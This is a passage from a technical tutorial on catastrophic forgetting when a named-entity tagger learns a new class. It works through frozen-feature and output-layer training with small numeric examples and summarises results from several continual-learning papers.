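Suppose the frozen lower layers turn every input of class A into the features (1, 0) and every input of class B into (0, 1). In the tagger, A and B could be persons and organisations. Earlier training has given A the weight row (3, 0) and B the weight row (0, 3), and there are no biases. An input of class A then scores 3 for A and 0 for B, and an input of class B scores 0 for A and 3 for B, so the network classifies both correctly.

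Now add a class C whose inputs all have the features (1, 1). Its row starts at (0, 0), and training uses only examples of C, with softmax over all three classes and a learning rate of 1.

At the first step, an input of class C scores 3 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The update rule subtracts 0.488 times the features (1, 1) from each old row and adds 0.976 times the same features to C's row. A's row becomes (2.512, −0.488). Its first number, which identifies inputs of class A, has fallen even though the training data contained no such inputs.

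Let $a$ be the total amount subtracted so far from each number in an old row. A's row is then $(3-a, -a)$. Each number in C's row rises by the combined amount subtracted from the two old rows, so C's row is $(2a, 2a)$. An input of class A scores $3-a$ for A and $2a$ for C, so the network classifies it as C once $a$ exceeds 1. The values of $a$ after the first four steps are 0.488, 0.829, 0.938 and 1.001, so the network loses class A at the fourth step. By symmetry, it loses class B at the same step, and from then on it classifies every input as C.

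The network still loses both old classes if we also freeze the old rows, so that only C's row changes. The two numbers in C's row stay equal and grow in successive steps to 0.976, 1.827, 2.337, 2.609, 2.788, 2.920 and 3.025. After the seventh step, an input of class A still scores 3 for A but scores 3.025 for C. The table shows the scores of an input of class A in both versions.

| Steps of training on C | Score for A, all rows trained | Score for C, all rows trained | Score for A, old rows frozen | Score for C, old rows frozen |
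|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.512 | 0.976 | 3 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 2.171 | 1.658 | 3 | 1.827 |
| 3 | 2.062 | 1.876 | 3 | 2.337 |
| 4 | 1.999 | 2.002 | 3 | 2.609 |
| 5 | 1.954 | 2.092 | 3 | 2.788 |
| 6 | 1.919 | 2.162 | 3 | 2.920 |
| 7 | 1.890 | 2.220 | 3 | 3.025 |

No feature changed in either version, and the frozen features are good enough to separate all three classes. With the old rows unchanged, a row of (2, 2) for C would classify everything correctly. An input of class A would score 3 for A and 2 for C, and an input of class C would score 3 for A and 4 for C. Any row with both entries equal to the same value between 1.5 and 3 would also work. Training reaches this range at the second step but leaves it at the seventh, because increasing the weights in C's row keeps lowering the loss on examples of C.

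Stopping early would therefore have worked, but the new data don't show when to stop. If tested only on new examples, the network would seem to benefit from more training, because it keeps becoming more confident about them. A smaller learning rate delays the forgetting but doesn't prevent it. At a rate of 0.1, when all rows are trained, class A is lost after about 50 steps instead of four.

### Overlap between old and new features

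The example is a case of a general formula. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, analyse a network that trains normally on its first task and then, on the second, trains only its output layer. They call this the frozen-feature model. In the notation used so far, one training step changes the logit of class $c$ for an old input $x$ by

$$\Delta z_c(x) = -\alpha \sum_{x'} \big(h(x)\cdot h(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c(x')},$$

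where the sum runs over the new examples $x'$ and $h$ is the vector of frozen features.

The formula holds because each new example $x'$ moves the row of class $c$ along its features $h(x')$, by an amount proportional to the gradient of its loss. The old input's score for class $c$ is the dot product of that row and $h(x)$, so it changes in proportion to the overlap $h(x)\cdot h(x')$. In the example, the overlap between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1 and the gradient for A is 0.488, so the score for A falls by 0.488 at the first step.

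If an old input has zero overlap with every new example, training on those examples never changes its scores. For example, if class C's only nonzero feature were a third number that is zero for A and B, training would change only the third number in each row, which does not affect the scores of A and B inputs. When the overlap is small but not zero, Ramasesh and colleagues show that one step changes the scores by at most the product of the learning rate, the length of the vector of overlaps and the length of the vector of loss gradients.

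A bias in the output layer adds 1 to every overlap, because changing the bias shifts the output by the same amount for every input. Inputs with perpendicular features therefore still interfere with each other. The effect is probably small in practice, since the overlap between two vectors of several hundred features is usually much larger than 1.

Ramasesh and colleagues checked the formula by controlling the overlap. They trained a small network to tell cars from planes and froze its features. They then rotated the features of cats and horses by a chosen angle and trained the output layer on them. The network forgot less as the angle grew. When the rotation made the new features perpendicular to the old ones, the network forgot nothing, although its output weights changed as much as they did without the rotation, so a large change in the weights is not itself a sign of forgetting.

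Forgetting in this model requires both overlap and labels that push the rows the wrong way. If the second data set is identical to the first, the overlaps are as large as they can be, but this only trains the output layer for longer on the same data. Training on C in the example is harmful because every training input pushes the rows of A and B down and none pushes them back up.

This suggests that forgetting should be worst when the new data are moderately similar to the old. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this on image networks by blending the original training images and labels with those of a dissimilar pair of classes, in varying proportions. Forgetting was most severe at intermediate blends. The network also forgot less if its initial training included a third category, "other", filled with images from unrelated classes. This category encouraged the network to give unfamiliar images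 different features from the two classes it was learning.

The tagger's O label is such a category, and place names were labelled O in its first training data. Its features for "Baghdad" should therefore overlap less with its features for persons than they would have without that label. But they may overlap heavily with the features of ordinary words, so training on locations could affect O more than persons.

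Pretrained language models start at a disadvantage here. Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, found that Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million weights, gives short user requests features that lie in a narrow cone rather than spreading out in all directions. Vectors in a narrow cone have large positive overlaps, so a training step on almost any new example also changes the scores of almost any old one.

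### Frozen networks with real data

Lesort and colleagues trained only the output layer of networks that had already been trained on other images. They distinguish three causes of forgetting: changes to the output weights of the old classes, interference between classes that were never trained against each other, and representation drift. Freezing the lower layers prevents drift but not the other two.

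In an experiment that added ten everyday image classes two at a time, most of the imbalance between the biases of recent and older classes came from changes to the biases of the pair learned just before. But removing the biases from the output layer made no noticeable difference to accuracy in any of the experiments, which casts doubt on methods that correct only the biases.

Interference is harder to see because it can occur when no old row has changed. If two classes have similar features and their rows were learned at different times, training has never pushed the rows apart. Lesort and colleagues estimated the risk by comparing the angle between a class's features and its own row with the angles between those features and the other rows. For some pairs of classes, the angles were close enough to make confusion likely. In the second version of the example, where the old rows are frozen,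 interference causes all of the forgetting.

They also compared new classes with new examples of known classes. In one sequence, each round showed the same ten kinds of object in a different setting, and there was no sign of forgetting. In another, the labels stayed the same but their content changed. For example, "aquatic mammals" went from beavers to dolphins, otters, seals and whales. In that sequence, all the output layers they tried forgot earlier examples. This fits the frozen-feature model, since the new examples pushed a known class's row towards different features instead of reinforcing the old ones.

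Lesort and colleagues tried the strict masking from the previous section, which they call single masking, and group masking, which updates the rows of every class in the current batch. Both helped when classes arrived in stages. When all the classes were trained together, however, single masking reduced accuracy from 76 to 27 per cent on 50 objects and from 29 to 2 per cent on 200 species of birds.

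The exception was an output layer that scores each class by the cosine of the angle between its row and the features, ignoring the lengths of both. On the 50 objects, single masking raised this layer's accuracy from 54 to 63 per cent, which was still lower than that of an ordinary output layer without masking.

Zheng, Qiu and Ma tested similar combinations on CLINC150, a collection of text requests with 150 possible intentions. They added the classes in 15 groups of ten and stored no old examples. The table gives the accuracy over all 150 classes after the last group. "Cosine" means that the output layer ignores the lengths of its rows and of the features, and "warm-up" means that they briefly trained the whole network on the first group before freezing.

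| What trained on each new group | Output layer | Final accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ordinary | 9.3 |
| Whole network | cosine | 6.0 |
| All rows, lower layers frozen | cosine | 6.1 |
| Lower layers and new rows, old rows frozen | cosine | 64.3 |
| New rows only | cosine | 62.7 |
| New rows only, after warm-up | ordinary | 19.1 |
| New rows only, after warm-up | cosine | 76.0 |

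Freezing the lower layers and training all the rows of the output layer gave 6.1 per cent accuracy, about what the network would score by getting only the last group of classes right. Freezing the rows for the old classes as well raised accuracy to 62.7 per cent. Freezing only those rows did equally well, so on this task nearly all the protection against forgetting came from freezing them.

The two warm-up results match the second version of the two-feature example. Freezing everything old still gave only 19.1 per cent with ordinary rows, because the new rows were free to grow, compared with 76.0 per cent with the cosine. In the example, an input of class A has a cosine of 1 with A's row and 0.71 with a row pointing along (1, 1), however long that row becomes. Lengthening C's row therefore can't give C a higher score than A on inputs of class A.

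Row length is not always the main problem, however. When Zheng, Qiu and Ma let the whole network train on each group, the old rows turned away from the directions that had originally worked, and the new rows did not end up longer than the old ones. The cosine does not correct this change in direction, so it helps only when the old rows are frozen.

Their results for name taggers are closer to the running example. They trained all of BERT's layers on the first group of types, then trained only the new rows. On OntoNotes 5, this gave a final score of 67.0, compared with 4.4 when the whole network kept training and 58.1 for the best of ten specialised methods. On the medical collection I2B2, the three scores were 71.8, 5.3 and 49.1. On the fine-grained Few-NERD types, it scored 28.1, below the best specialised method's 34.7.

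For these taggers, the ordinary output layer did much better than the cosine version, which scored only 29.1 on OntoNotes. This is the reverse of the result on requests, probably because new text for a tagger always contains many words labelled O. If the row for locations grows too long, the tagger starts to label those words as locations, and training on the loss corrects the row. In the collection of requests, every training example belonged to a new class, so training had no such examples to correct the new rows. Freezing both the lower layers and the old rows is therefore a reasonable starting point for a tagger, provided that its features already suit the new type.

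### Where output-only training forgets almost nothing

Some experiments seem to contradict all this. Most recently, Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) found almost no forgetting when they froze the lower layers and trained only the output layer (*Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*).

They took the 50 classes with the most recordings from each of two sound collections, AudioSet and FSD50K. A new convolutional network first learned 30 classes, then the other 20 in four rounds of five, with no recordings from earlier rounds kept for training. For the output-only version, they froze all the convolutional layers after the first round, along with the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between layers. They label this version "finetune" in their tables, though the word usually means training every layer.

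Forgetting here is the average change in a round's score between when the network learned that round and later stages. With classes assigned to rounds at random, averaged over five assignments, output-only training lost 0.5 points on both AudioSet and FSD50K. Distillation, which trains the extended network to copy the old one's outputs, lost 3.5 points on AudioSet and 6.8 on FSD50K. Methods that protected between 12.5 and 100 per cent of the most important convolutional weights lost between 13 and 22 points.

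The version that protected 100 per cent of those weights should have behaved much like output-only training, yet it lost 13.8 points on AudioSet. Only output-only training explicitly froze batch normalisation, which may explain the difference. If the batch normalisation layers keep adapting to new recordings, the features change even though the convolutional weights do not. Anyone freezing such a network should check whether these layers are still adapting.

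The near absence of forgetting depends on the output layer as well as the frozen features. Each class had its own yes/no output, because a recording can contain several sounds, and the loss covered only the five classes of the current round. The new recordings therefore produced no gradient for the old classes' rows of weights. Since neither the features nor these rows changed, the old outputs give a recording the same scores as before.

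Casciotti and Mesaros scored the network with mean average precision. For each class, this metric ranks the recordings by their score and measures whether those with the sound come first, then averages the results over classes. It doesn't compare scores between classes, so a new output that gives high scores to everything can't reduce the measured accuracy for an old sound.

The same happens in the two-feature example with a yes/no output for C and a loss that leaves out A and B. After one step, C's row is (0.5, 0.5). An input of class A still gets a probability of 0.95 for A, but now also 0.62 for C. If the network can report several classes, it still finds A but wrongly adds C. That error counts against the new class, so a test of forgetting doesn't detect it. If the network must choose one class, A stays ahead for about 200 steps, compared with seven under softmax with the old rows frozen.

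In the sound experiments, recordings of the other four new classes served as negative examples for each new output. A tagger that learns only locations has no negative examples except the words labelled O.

*Class-Incremental Learning for Multi-Label Audio Classification* (Mulimani and Mesaros, 2024), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, separates the effects of the loss and the freezing. It used the same division of AudioSet into 30 classes and four groups of five. The network began with an F1 of 45.2 on the first 30 classes. It lost all 45.2 points, averaged over the four rounds, when the whole network was trained with no protection. It still lost 39.2 when the loss was limited to the new outputs but the lower layers kept training, and it lost 0.9 when the lower layers and the old rows were frozen. Limiting the loss to the new outputs therefore does little to prevent forgetting if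 the features change, and freezing the features helps only if the old rows are protected too.

*SSUL* (2021), the segmentation method that freezes both, uses separate yes/no outputs for a related reason. It reports that softmax could cause significant forgetting of past classes when the labels for background pixels were unreliable, because softmax makes each score depend on the others.

Results from text encoders agree with the sound experiments. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that forgetting fell most sharply when training was nearly limited to the classifier or to small added modules. The paper suggests that the network reuses its pretrained layers and learns the rest in "limited task-specific heads" or the added modules. Like Li and Hoiem's experiments, it used separate outputs, so its results can't be carried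 over to one softmax shared by every class.

### Calculating the rows instead of training them

If gradient steps on the output layer cause the damage, one alternative is to calculate its rows from the frozen features. The simplest method stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns an input to the class with the nearest average, as Rebuffi and colleagues do in *iCaRL*. Adding a class means calculating one more average, which leaves the others unchanged.

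In the two-feature example, the averages are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. An input of class A is at distance 0 from its own average and distance 1 from C's. The method classifies all three classes correctly, and further examples of C can't change this. It can also be written as an ordinary output layer in which each row is the class average $\mu_c$ and each bias is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. An input of class A then scores 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C. Without the biases, it would score 1 for both A and C.

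Plain distance treats every feature as equally informative. Linear discriminant analysis corrects this with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary, and vary together, within a class. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) gives the resulting output layer as

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_c \cdot w_c + \log \pi_c,$$

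where $\pi_c$ is the expected share of class $c$. Differences along directions in which all classes vary a lot then count for less. All classes share one matrix, so the storage is modest. For a tagger with 768 features it is about 590,000 numbers plus 768 for each class.

The shared matrix can be updated as classes arrive or fixed at the start. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) fixes it and keeps a running average of a frozen pretrained network's features for each class. Adding a class then changes nothing that the old classes use, so the method has no catastrophic forgetting. It also needs only a few examples of each new class, because it only has to estimate their average.

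Estimating the covariance itself takes many more examples. When Lesort and colleagues trained output layers on 500 images of the 50 objects, discriminant analysis reached 18 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 for class averages and 62 for an ordinary trained layer. With 1,000 images, the figures were 60, 63 and 69. With all the images, discriminant analysis was the best at 79 per cent, compared with 72 for class averages and 76 for the trained layer.

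*TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared such classifiers on nine image collections, all with a frozen copy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. The classes were added either in ten equal groups or with half of them in the first group and the rest in five more. The classifier based on class averages reached the same final accuracy under both schedules on eight of the nine collections, and differed by 0.03 points on the ninth. A classifier with a separate covariance matrix for each class gave identical results under both schedules on all nine. The schedule made almost no difference, as expected of a method that does not forget.

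Accuracy still falls as classes are added, because there are more to confuse. A calculated row for locations can cause some organisations to be classified as locations if the two have similar features. But the same would happen if all the classes had been present from the start.

With the classes split into ten equal groups, classifying with the class averages gave a mean final accuracy of 72.4 per cent over the nine collections, and using a separate covariance matrix for each class raised it to 75.9 per cent. The best of four methods that adapt CLIP to each new group reached 77.6 per cent. TAP, which keeps CLIP frozen, reached 80.6 per cent. It mixes each class's own covariance matrix with the shared one and combines the result with scores from written descriptions of the classes.

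Most of TAP's advantage seems to come from the covariance estimate. On ImageNet-R, a collection of 200 classes, its final accuracy was 71.2 per cent with separate matrices alone, 81.3 after mixing in the shared matrix, and 83.1 after also adding the descriptions. The best adapting method reached 80.8, slightly less than TAP without descriptions. TAP also trained quickly because it computed no gradients through the network. All ten rounds took 161 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 1,729 and 2,410 seconds for two of the adapting methods.

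These methods depend on the features staying frozen, because the stored averages describe where the old classes were when the averages were calculated. In *SPARS*, Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026) let part of the network keep training and replace the biased output layer with a discriminant classifier at test time. They warn that the averages of old classes can become less reliable when the features shift.

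Applying the idea to an existing tagger raises two further difficulties. First, the tagger's trained rows are not class averages, so the averages for persons, organisations and miscellaneous names have to be calculated from the original data. If those data are gone, the names that the tagger finds in the new text could replace them, but they would include the tagger's mistakes. Second, O covers words as different as "official", "heads" and a full stop, so one average describes it poorly. O's original examples also include place names that now belong to the new class.

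## Training only the output layer: why new classes may be learned badly

Freezing the lower layers and the old rows can protect the old classes, as the results for name taggers showed. But the new rows then depend on features learned for other classes. If those features are nearly the same for place names and ordinary words, the output layer can't separate the two, however long it trains.

### When two kinds of word share their features

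Suppose the frozen lower layers give the same features to 1,000 positions in the new text. Place names fill 200 of these positions, and the other 800 hold ordinary words with the label O. A logit depends only on the features and the output weights, so all 1,000 positions get the same probability $p$ of being a location. If O gets the rest, the total loss is

$$L = -200\log p - 800\log(1-p).$$

A position contributes $p-1$ to the gradient of the location logit if its label is location, and $p$ if its label is O. Summed over the 200 location positions and 800 O positions, the gradient is $1000p - 200$, which is zero when $p = 0.2$. No output layer can achieve a lower loss. O then has a probability of 0.8 at every position, so the tagger never predicts a location. It is right at 80 per cent of the positions, but its F1 for locations is zero.

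Giving the locations more weight in the loss doesn't help. If each one counts five times, $p$ rises to 0.56 and the tagger marks all 1,000 positions as locations. It then finds every place name, but four out of five of its marks are wrong, and F1 is only 33.

Real features usually differ slightly. Suppose one feature is 0.1 at the place names and 0 at the ordinary words, and all the others are identical. An output layer can separate the two groups, but to give place names a location probability of 0.9 and ordinary words 0.1, the location row's weight on that feature must exceed the O row's by about 44. If the feature were 1 at the place names, a difference of 4.4 would be enough. The gradient for this weight is also a tenth as large, because it is proportional to the feature. With plain gradient steps, the weight must therefore move ten times as far in steps a tenth as large, so training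 takes roughly 100 times as long. If training stops early or penalises large weights, the weight may never become large enough. Training the lower layers could instead enlarge the difference between the features.

### How the original training blurs a hidden class

The tagger's original data labelled every place name O, and this pushes the features of place names and ordinary words in similar directions. The loss changes with the features at the rate

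$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the row of class $k$. For a word labelled O, training the lower layers therefore pushes the features towards the O row and away from the rows of the name types. "Baghdad" and "official" both get this push. The loss is low as long as both words score high for O, whether or not their features still differ.

Late in training, the features of all examples with the same label often shrink towards a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, the tagger would be in the position of the 1,000-word example. To test how much detail survives, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of a collection of small images into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five merged labels. The features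 shrank towards five points, but around each point the two original classes still formed separate clusters. An algorithm that groups similar features recovered the original classes without their labels. An output layer trained on these recovered classes reached 93 per cent accuracy on the original ten, about the same as a network trained on ten labels from the start.

The features preserved less detail when the merged classes were alike. Yang and colleagues trained another network on 100 classes merged into 20 groups of related things. Crabs became mixed with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, although buses and trains stayed distinct from the two-wheelers. When they merged the same 100 classes at random, the classes stayed much further apart. The result also depends on the network's design. In the ten-class experiment, two designs preserved the detail and a third, VGG, did not.

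For a tagger, this suggests that "Baghdad" may stay distinct from "official" even though both are labelled O. Names of similar types that are all labelled O are more likely to merge. Ma and colleagues found that new types became harder to learn after several rounds of being labelled O, and they gave this explanation.

Collapse tends to be strongest near the output. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares the top layers of an image network trained on 100 classes with the layers below them. The top layers gave the examples of each class almost identical features. On those 100 classes, the error was 13.6 per cent with the top layers and 16.4 per cent with the layers below. But on eight other image collections, the average error was 84.4 per cent with features from the top layers and 57.4 per cent with features from below. Output-only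 training uses the features of the last frozen layer, which can therefore be the best in the network for the old classes and a poor choice for new ones.

### The experiment with a hidden name type

Chen and Moschitti tested output-only training directly with the tagger of the running example. They tried four ways of training it on the new text:

- train only the output layer, including the transition scores if the tagger has a conditional random field;
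- train only the newly added part of the output layer, with its old part frozen too;
- train the full network, starting from the old tagger's weights;
- train the full network from random weights, as a baseline that uses nothing from the old tagger.

They repeated the experiment on I-CAB, a collection of Italian text. The hidden type was geopolitical entities, which are places with a government, such as countries and cities. Other locations were one of the old types. The table gives F1 on the new type alone, for taggers with a conditional random field (CRF) and with plain softmax. The last row is for full-network training with an added component called an adapter.

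| Training on the new text | English, CRF | English, softmax | Italian, CRF | Italian, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 45.9 | 86.1 | 52.5 | 10.3 |
| Output layer only, old part frozen | 68.7 | 84.9 | 41.8 | 13.8 |
| Full network | 89.0 | 89.4 | 71.9 | 61.4 |
| Full network from random weights | 90.2 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 67.8 |
| Full network with adapter | 90.7 | 89.3 | 75.6 | 68.0 |

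A network trained from random weights on the same text learned the new type better than the frozen networks did in all four columns, so a shortage of examples can't explain the low scores in the first two rows. The gap was largest for the Italian softmax tagger, which scored 10.3 with output-only training and 61.4 with full training.

The gap is much smaller for the English softmax tagger, at 86.1 against 89.4. Its features must still have separated most place names from ordinary words, or no output layer could have scored so well. This fits the finding that dissimilar classes can keep separate features even when they share a label. The Italian task may have been harder because the new type resembled an old one. The old tagger had to learn to label countries and cities as O but some other places as locations, which could have pushed the features of the two groups apart.

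The English CRF results are harder to explain. Freezing the old part of the output layer raised F1 on locations from 45.9 to 68.7, even though training the whole output layer could in principle have reached the same weights. The frozen features therefore allowed a score above 45.9, and the way the output layer trained must account for part of the shortfall. In Italian, training the whole output layer did better, with an F1 of 52.5 against 41.8 for training only the new part. Chen and Moschitti give one score per setting and don't report variation between runs, so chance may also have played a part.

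They offer two reasons why full training works better. The new text still contains persons, organisations and miscellaneous names, so training on it can keep improving every layer for the old types. Also, what the old tagger learned about O makes the new type harder to learn, and the lower layers need to change to undo this.

Their scores support the point about O more strongly. In three of the four columns, full training from the old weights did slightly worse on the new type than training from random weights, as would happen if the old weights held back learning. The evidence for the other reason is weaker. In three of the four comparisons, output-only and full training scored within 0.2 points of each other on the old types. Only the Italian CRF tagger showed a clear gap, scoring 69.6 with output-only training and 74.9 with full training.

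The old weights were still useful overall. In every column, full training from the old tagger's weights scored 0.6 to 7.3 points higher on all types combined than full training from random weights.

The study's main limitation is that the new text had labels for both old and new types. This kept the old classes in training, so the English CRF tagger's F1 on the old types fell only from 91.35 to 90.83 with full training. Chen and Moschitti conclude that the benefit of updating all the weights outweighs the forgetting, but this may not hold for text with only locations marked.

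### An adapter between the old and new taggers

The adapter is meant to correct the disagreement between the old and new labels. Chen and Moschitti keep the old tagger as a separate frozen copy and run it alongside the new one. The adapter is a small recurrent network that reads the old tagger's label scores for the whole sentence word by word, in both directions. For each word $t$, it produces a vector $a_t$ with one number per label, and the final scores are

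$$z'_t = z_t + a_t,$$

where $z_t$ contains the new tagger's own scores. The adapter trains together with all the layers of the new tagger.

For "Baghdad", the old tagger might give O a score of 4 and organisation a score of 1, while for "official" it gives O a much larger lead. The adapter could learn that when O has a small lead in a certain kind of sentence, the word is often a place name, and raise the location score there. It could also keep the old tagger's scores for persons nearly unchanged, which would help preserve the old types.

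Adding the adapter to full training raised F1 on the new type by 1.8 points for the English CRF tagger, 3.7 for the Italian CRF tagger and 6.5 for the Italian softmax tagger. The English softmax tagger didn't improve. Chen and Moschitti then hid each of the four types in turn in both languages. With the CRF taggers, the adapter raised the overall score in all eight cases, by 0.04 to 3.15 points. It helped most when they used only 10 or 25 per cent of the new text, and training with it took fewer passes over the data. However, the adapter requires running both the original tagger and the new one.

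### Other networks that could not learn while frozen

The French tagger of Zhang and colleagues, which had seen its new types labelled O during its original training, learned none of them when only their output rows could train. Poor features may not fully explain this failure, because the tagger also learned none of the new types when its lower layers could train and only the old rows, including O, were frozen.

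When the O row could train as well, the model began to learn. F1 reached 58.7 for phone numbers and 30.1 for email addresses, close to the 61.5 and 33.3 from joint training, though customer IDs scored only 8.5 against 32.6. A frozen O row can therefore block learning even if the features are free to change, so the features may not have been the only cause of the failure when everything was frozen. It's not obvious why the frozen row blocked learning so completely, since the new rows could in principle grow until they outscored O. It is worth letting the O row train when freezing the rows of the old name types, but if the old names in the new text are labelled O, the O row may start to score highest on them.

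Freezing can also hurt classes that were never labelled O in earlier training. In *Update Frequently, Update Fast*, Lialin, Goel and colleagues (2020) studied semantic parsing, which turns a request such as "Call Mary" into a formal command for a voice assistant. They held back between 90 and 99 per cent of the training examples of one class, trained a network on the rest, and then updated it with the held-back examples. The network had an encoder that reads the request, a decoder that builds the command, and output parts that choose labels or copy words from the request. They tried freezing each of these and various combinations. Freezing always did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and training only the output parts did particularly badly.

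Lialin and colleagues infer that rare classes benefit mainly from new features, and less from reusing existing ones. The original data contained between 9 and 95 examples of each class they tested, all correctly labelled, so the network had not learned to treat these classes as "other". It may have seen too few examples to develop features for them. Because the classes were rare but not new, the study is weaker evidence about adding a class that the network could not predict at all.

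### When frozen features are good enough

If poor features are the problem, freezing should do little harm in a network whose features already suit the new data. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) provides such a case. The researchers pretrained a network to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors, using recordings of 51 people doing 18 activities. They then trained it on eight people from another collection, one person at a time, with a list of 12 activities.

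When the whole network was trained, accuracy on each new person was 96.5 per cent right after training on that person's data. When the pretrained layers were frozen and only the output layer was trained, it was 93.9 per cent. Freezing also reduced average forgetting from 39.7 to 17.5 points, so final accuracy over all eight people rose from 56.7 to 76.5 per cent. On three other datasets, freezing lowered accuracy on new people by 1.2 to 4.9 points and again reduced forgetting.

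These results fit the explanation, but they don't test it on new classes. Each new person moved differently, but the list of activities stayed the same. The network had also never been trained to treat the activities as "other". Rahimi Azghan and colleagues say that freezing would hurt performance more if the pretraining data differed greatly from the new data, and that unfreezing some layers might then be better.

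They also tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding trainable layers between the frozen network and the output layer. Adding three layers raised accuracy on new people from 93.9 to 95.3 per cent, but forgetting rose from 17.5 to 25.3 points. With their own method, which only scales the existing features up or down, forgetting was 16.2 points, but accuracy on new people was 93.8 per cent, about the same as without the added layers.

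Broad pretraining makes frozen features more useful for classes nobody planned for. BERT's pretraining includes predicting missing words in ordinary text, a task that has no O label and favors features that distinguish place names from other words. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, tested its frozen features on the CoNLL named-entity task. Combining the top four layers gave an F1 only 0.3 points below that of fine-tuning the whole model. However, the test also trained a new recurrent network between the frozen features and the output layer, so it was not output-only training.

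Liu and Huang (2023), in *Teamwork Is Not Always Good*, kept pretrained BERT frozen and added name types, events and relations in groups. They trained separate output rows for each group and gave O a fixed score, so every group's scores were compared with the same number. Across six tasks, their methods scored up to 44.7 F1 points higher than earlier ones. An important difference from Chen and Moschitti's tagger is that BERT's features had never been trained with the future classes labelled O, though BERT is also a much larger network.

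Qiu and colleagues later compared Liu and Huang's method, which freezes BERT, with methods that keep training it. On the medical collection I2B2, with one type added at a time, the frozen method had a higher final F1 than the best earlier method that kept training BERT (37.0 against 34.2), but a lower average over all the rounds (46.9 against 50.2). This is consistent with frozen features learning each type less well but losing less over time. Qiu and colleagues' own method, which trains BERT with several protections for the old types, did better on both measures, with a final F1 of 43.9 and an average of 56.9.

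Even very broad pretraining may not make up for keeping a model's layers frozen. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) used frozen features from Gemma-4-31B, a language model with 31 billion weights, to find private information in text. The best version, which had an extra trainable layer before the output, scored 75.8. XLM-R-large, a much smaller model with all its layers trained, averaged 83.2 over five runs.

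The new classes also need to be similar enough to the old ones for the existing features to apply. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) found that collapse can help when the new classes come from the same distribution as the old ones. Their examples then also form tight clusters, and an output layer needs very few of them to learn each class. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) trained a network on 60 classes of everyday images, then added species of birds with five examples of each. Methods that froze the network after the initial training did substantially worse, because their features could not adapt to the birds.

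Frozen features are therefore most promising when pretraining was broad, the new classes resemble the old ones, and the new classes were not labelled O in the old data. The tagger in the running example meets only the second condition, because place names appear in the same news stories as the other names. But frozen features can still work when the new classes were labelled O. The BERT tagger that Zheng, Qiu and Ma froze after its first group of types reached 67.0 on OntoNotes 5, although the later types were probably also labelled O in its first round of training.

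To check whether the frozen features are good enough, one can run a short trial: hold back some of the labelled place names, train only the output layer on the rest, and train a spare copy of the whole network on the same text. If the two networks score about the same on the held-back names, the frozen features are probably adequate. A gap like the 51 points in the Italian softmax experiment would mean that the lower layers, or at least a new layer above them, need to train.

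## Training the whole network

If the frozen features can't separate place names from ordinary words, the lower layers have to change. Fine-tuning the whole network lets them change, and the output layer determines which direction the features move.

### How the output layer moves the features

The gradient on the features $h$, which is $\sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,w_k$, follows from the chain rule: the loss changes with logit $z_k$ at the rate $p_k - t_k$, and $z_k$ changes with $h$ at the rate $w_k$. For an example of a new class, $1 - p_{\text{new}}$ equals the sum of the old classes' probabilities, so the push on the features, which is minus the gradient, becomes

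$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_{k\ \text{old}} p_k\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_k).$$

Training on an example of a new class moves its features away from each old class's row and towards the new class's row, in proportion to the probability the network gives that old class. When the tagger first trains on "Baghdad" labelled as a location, O has a probability of 0.91, so nearly all of the movement is away from the O row and towards the location row. When only the output layer is trained, the features stay fixed.

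If the location row starts as a copy of the O row, the difference between the two rows is zero, so O contributes nothing to the gradient on the representation of "Baghdad". The other old classes have a combined probability below 0.1, so the representation barely moves until training separates the two rows in the output layer.

If a person's name is wrongly labelled O, training similarly pushes its representation towards the O row, and freezing the old rows would not stop this.

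### Why the old inputs move as well

The features are not weights, so training moves them indirectly, by changing the lower layers that compute them. Those layers also process the old inputs. To a first approximation, a step on a new example $x'$ changes the features of any other input $x$ by

$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\alpha\, J(x)\,J(x')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x')},$$

where $J(x)$ records how strongly each feature of $x$ responds to each weight in the lower layers. If $x$ and $x'$ rely on the same weights, $x$ moves too, even if it never appears in the new data. Researchers call this representation drift.

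The two-feature example shows how much damage it can do. Suppose the lower layers are a single trainable matrix that initially passes its input through unchanged. At first, class A has the features (1, 0) as before, B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). The output rows again start at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). Training uses only examples of C, now with a learning rate of 0.1.

The first step moves C's features from (1, 1) to (0.71, 0.71), away from both old rows. It also moves A's features from (1, 0) to (0.85, −0.15), because A's input shares its first number with C's. This lowers the score for A on a class A input from 3 to 2.53. Training just the output layer would have lowered it to 2.95.

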